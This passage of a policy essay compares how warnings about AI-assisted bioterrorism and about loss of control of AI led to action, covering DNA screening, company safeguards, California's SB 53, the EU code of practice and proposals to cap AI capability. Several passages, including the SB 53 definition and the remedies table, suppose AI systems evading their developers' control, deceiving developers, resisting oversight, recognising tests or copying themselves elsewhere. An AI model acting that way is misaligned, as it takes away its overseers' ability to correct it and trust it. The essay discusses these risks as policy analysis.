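The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded, so the policy affects most of the market, and a supplier may find it simplest to screen everyone, though it doesn't have to. The lone attacker in the misuse warnings is unlikely to hold a federal grant, so the policy stops that person only if suppliers screen customers they aren't required to screen. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes they will, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get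 enough money to do its part.

Only Congress can close the gap permanently. When NTI wrote on 12 November, more than three years after Biden's order, a requirement for all buyers was still only a proposal. Neither the Cotton and Klobuchar bill nor a similar House bill had become law. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

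Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening from 2022 to early 2026, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Twelve of the 18 were bills, letters, reports or strategy documents, so the count measures interest better than action. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the rise to several things that happened together, including Covid-19, new intelligence claims about state weapons programmes, AI, and an industry that wanted rules. This explanation is sensible, but it rests on timing and can't show how much AI contributed.

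The industry's support may explain action on this warning better than the message does. Large DNA companies already pay to screen orders, and a law would make their cheaper rivals pay too, so officials could act without fighting the companies they meant to regulate.

### What AI developers did

AI companies moved faster than the government. In 2023, Anthropic made an early if-then commitment to add protections once a model might seriously help someone make a biological or similar weapon. It applied those protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that point. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent two months later. By December 2025, OpenAI was describing GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices do severe biological harm, according to Transformer.

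The companies stated the danger and the safeguards together, so there is little doubt that one led to the other. This makes the safeguards the strongest example of a misuse warning leading to action. They are also unusually easy to reverse, because the companies wrote them and can rewrite them.

Besides the classifiers, Anthropic's 2025 protections included measures that made the model's weights harder for outsiders to steal. Anthropic added these protections because of a biological threshold, but securing the weights also matters for loss of control. People who want to start with misuse have hoped for this kind of carry-over.

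### Two sets of rules that name both dangers

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most capable models. Newsom had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier and then asked a group of experts for advice, which the new bill drew on. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

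Since January 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have had to publish and follow a plan for managing these risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own plan. This makes the voluntary safeguards somewhat harder to drop, although a company can still change its plan if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

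The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar mix. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

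Legislators heard about weapons and loss of control, and both texts cover both risks. This counts against the idea that only misuse can get into law, although the texts don't show whether the weapons clause helped the loss-of-control clause pass. Neither set of rules requires anyone to believe in extinction. In California, an AI system that escapes its developer's control and injures 51 people counts as a catastrophe. Campaigners who fear extinction got a legal duty because drafters turned their worry into an incident that someone could recognise and report.

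### What followed the warnings about extinction

The largest demands seem to have led to much less action. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they refused, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused and no government forced one to. The letter also warned about propaganda and lost jobs, so it was not purely about extinction, but loss of control was one of its main themes.

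The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement may have achieved more, although it contained no specific request. On 26 October 2023, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak quoted it in a speech announcing an AI Safety Institute to test new models. No extinction warning has come much closer to producing a public institution. The statement's influence on the institute is still partly inferred, because Sunak also warned in the speech that AI could make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons. His successors renamed the body the AI Security Institute in 2025 and focused it more on crime and national security.

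In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute tried again with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including people who agree on little else, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. No country has adopted the ban.

In a newer proposal, made on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They offered *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text,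 as a yardstick.

Within days, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on that measure and offered to work with OpenAI. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. A DNA company can check an order against a list, but there is no agreed way to measure how far an AI system's abilities are from a person's. The proposal binds no one, including OpenAI, until the companies agree on a measure and sign a commitment.

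Also on 30 November, the British prime minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. He has adopted much of the loss-of-control message, but for now the result is a plan for negotiations.

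By a simple count, warnings about misuse have led to more action than warnings about extinction, including a federal screening policy and working safeguards at the main companies. But extinction warnings usually come with much larger demands, and the size of the demand may matter as much as the danger behind it. Screening adds a check to an order that the seller still ships in nearly every case, while a pause or a ban would take away the product that AI companies exist to build. People worried about loss of control have sometimes got what they wanted when they asked for something modest, such as incident reports. People worried about biology are still waiting for measures that cover everybody, such as the Cotton and Klobuchar bill.

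### How far the remedies carry over

How much the remedies for bioterrorism and superintelligence overlap depends heavily on which remedy one has in mind.

| Measure | Against a biological attack by a small group | Against loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Finds out whether a model could help an attacker | Finds out whether a model deceives people or resists oversight, if it doesn't recognise the test |
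| Incident reporting | Alerts officials to suspicious users | Alerts officials to models that misbehave |
| Security of model weights | Keeps attackers from running a copy without safeguards | Keeps rivals from stealing a model and racing ahead, and makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere |
| Synthesis screening | Hinders anyone who orders dangerous DNA | Helps only if an AI system needs DNA |
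| Vaccines and disease surveillance | Reduce deaths after a release | Help only if an AI system uses a pathogen |
| A pause on more capable models | Stops new models from adding to the danger, but leaves existing ones in use | Delays the danger directly |

The top three rows carry over best, though less completely than the table suggests. A test of whether a model can answer virology questions doesn't measure whether it would lie to its developer, so somebody has to design a separate test for that. But both tests can use the same arrangement, a body with skilled staff, early access to models and enough authority to make a company listen.

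The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, could do this work, but it currently depends on voluntary talks with the companies. After Anthropic disclosed its five biological cases in September 2026, Bettelheim and Owens reported growing calls for compulsory government review. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, told them that the public needs to know that somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for "high-end national security risks". People worried about extinction also want an institution that does this.

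Much of what biosecurity experts want next belongs in the lower half of the table. In August 2026, the research organisation RAND published a roadmap with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Axios, they would control access to dangerous information, make materials harder to get, detect misuse early and deter attackers. RAND wants protection for biological design tools and their training data as well as for chatbots. Steph Guerra, the roadmap's lead author, proposed tiers of access, so that only legitimate scientists could use the data most open to misuse. The drawback is that open data has helped biologists make discoveries. Guerra said that AI had "luckily" not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, so there may still be time to set up such a system.

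RAND also treats preparation for outbreaks as a deterrent, because an attacker has less reason to release a pathogen if hospitals and vaccine makers could contain it quickly. As its title suggests, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from a Harvard team, makes the same argument. It has separate chapters on preventing attacks, detecting them, identifying who was responsible, and responding. The argument works for attackers who want a particular result, but less well for someone who wants to kill and doesn't much mind how many. It also doesn't obviously apply to an AI system that nobody controls, which could choose some other way to do harm.

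Kaelber argues that slowing the leading models or strengthening their safeguards would probably do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks, because the AI tools that matter most for designing biological products are not chatbots. If so, a campaign that won a pause by warning about pathogens would have won a policy poorly suited to stopping them. AI agents can now run some of those tools, which weakens the argument a little.

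### Whether one danger crowds out the other

Soares complains that years of talk about bioterrorism have done nothing to stop the race to superintelligence. The June letter on screening gives this some support. Four heads of AI companies signed it, but the duties it proposes fall on DNA suppliers. Congress could pass everything in the letter without changing how anyone builds or trains an AI system, and the companies could still point to their signatures as proof that they take safety seriously. This doesn't make screening a worse idea, but a campaigner who mainly fears superintelligence shouldn't count the letter as progress towards stopping it.

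Kaelber has the opposite worry, that loud arguments about AI doom will distract people from practical steps against viruses. He thinks extreme fears lead to unrealistic proposals, while biologists who dismiss AI altogether encourage complacency. Neither he nor Soares has measurements to support his concern.

California and the EU are the best evidence against both complaints, because their drafters covered weapons and loss of control in the same few pages. Attention is scarcer at other stages. A small agency such as NIST has to write screening standards, test the screening tools and maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and NTI points out that all of this is "subject to the availability of funding". If officials also told the same staff to test AI systems for loss of control, the staff would probably have to delay one job to do the other. Crowding out is more likely there than in public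 debate, and more money would fix much of it.

Many biological defences would be worth paying for even if AI chatbots didn't exist. In 王's account, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. Steph Batalis told Transformer that closing basic gaps in biological defence would give the most "bang for our buck". People can support such measures while doubting the warning about AI misuse. That helps those who give the warning, but it also makes the adoption of these measures poor evidence that the warning worked.

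A concrete danger doesn't guarantee action either. In 2025, AI companies were adding biological safeguards because they feared helping an attacker. That same year, the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the US health department's staff, according to Transformer, and greatly reduced the capacity of the agencies that track diseases and fund medical research. Officials cut these defences even though they had specific remedies, agencies to carry them out and a recent pandemic to remember.
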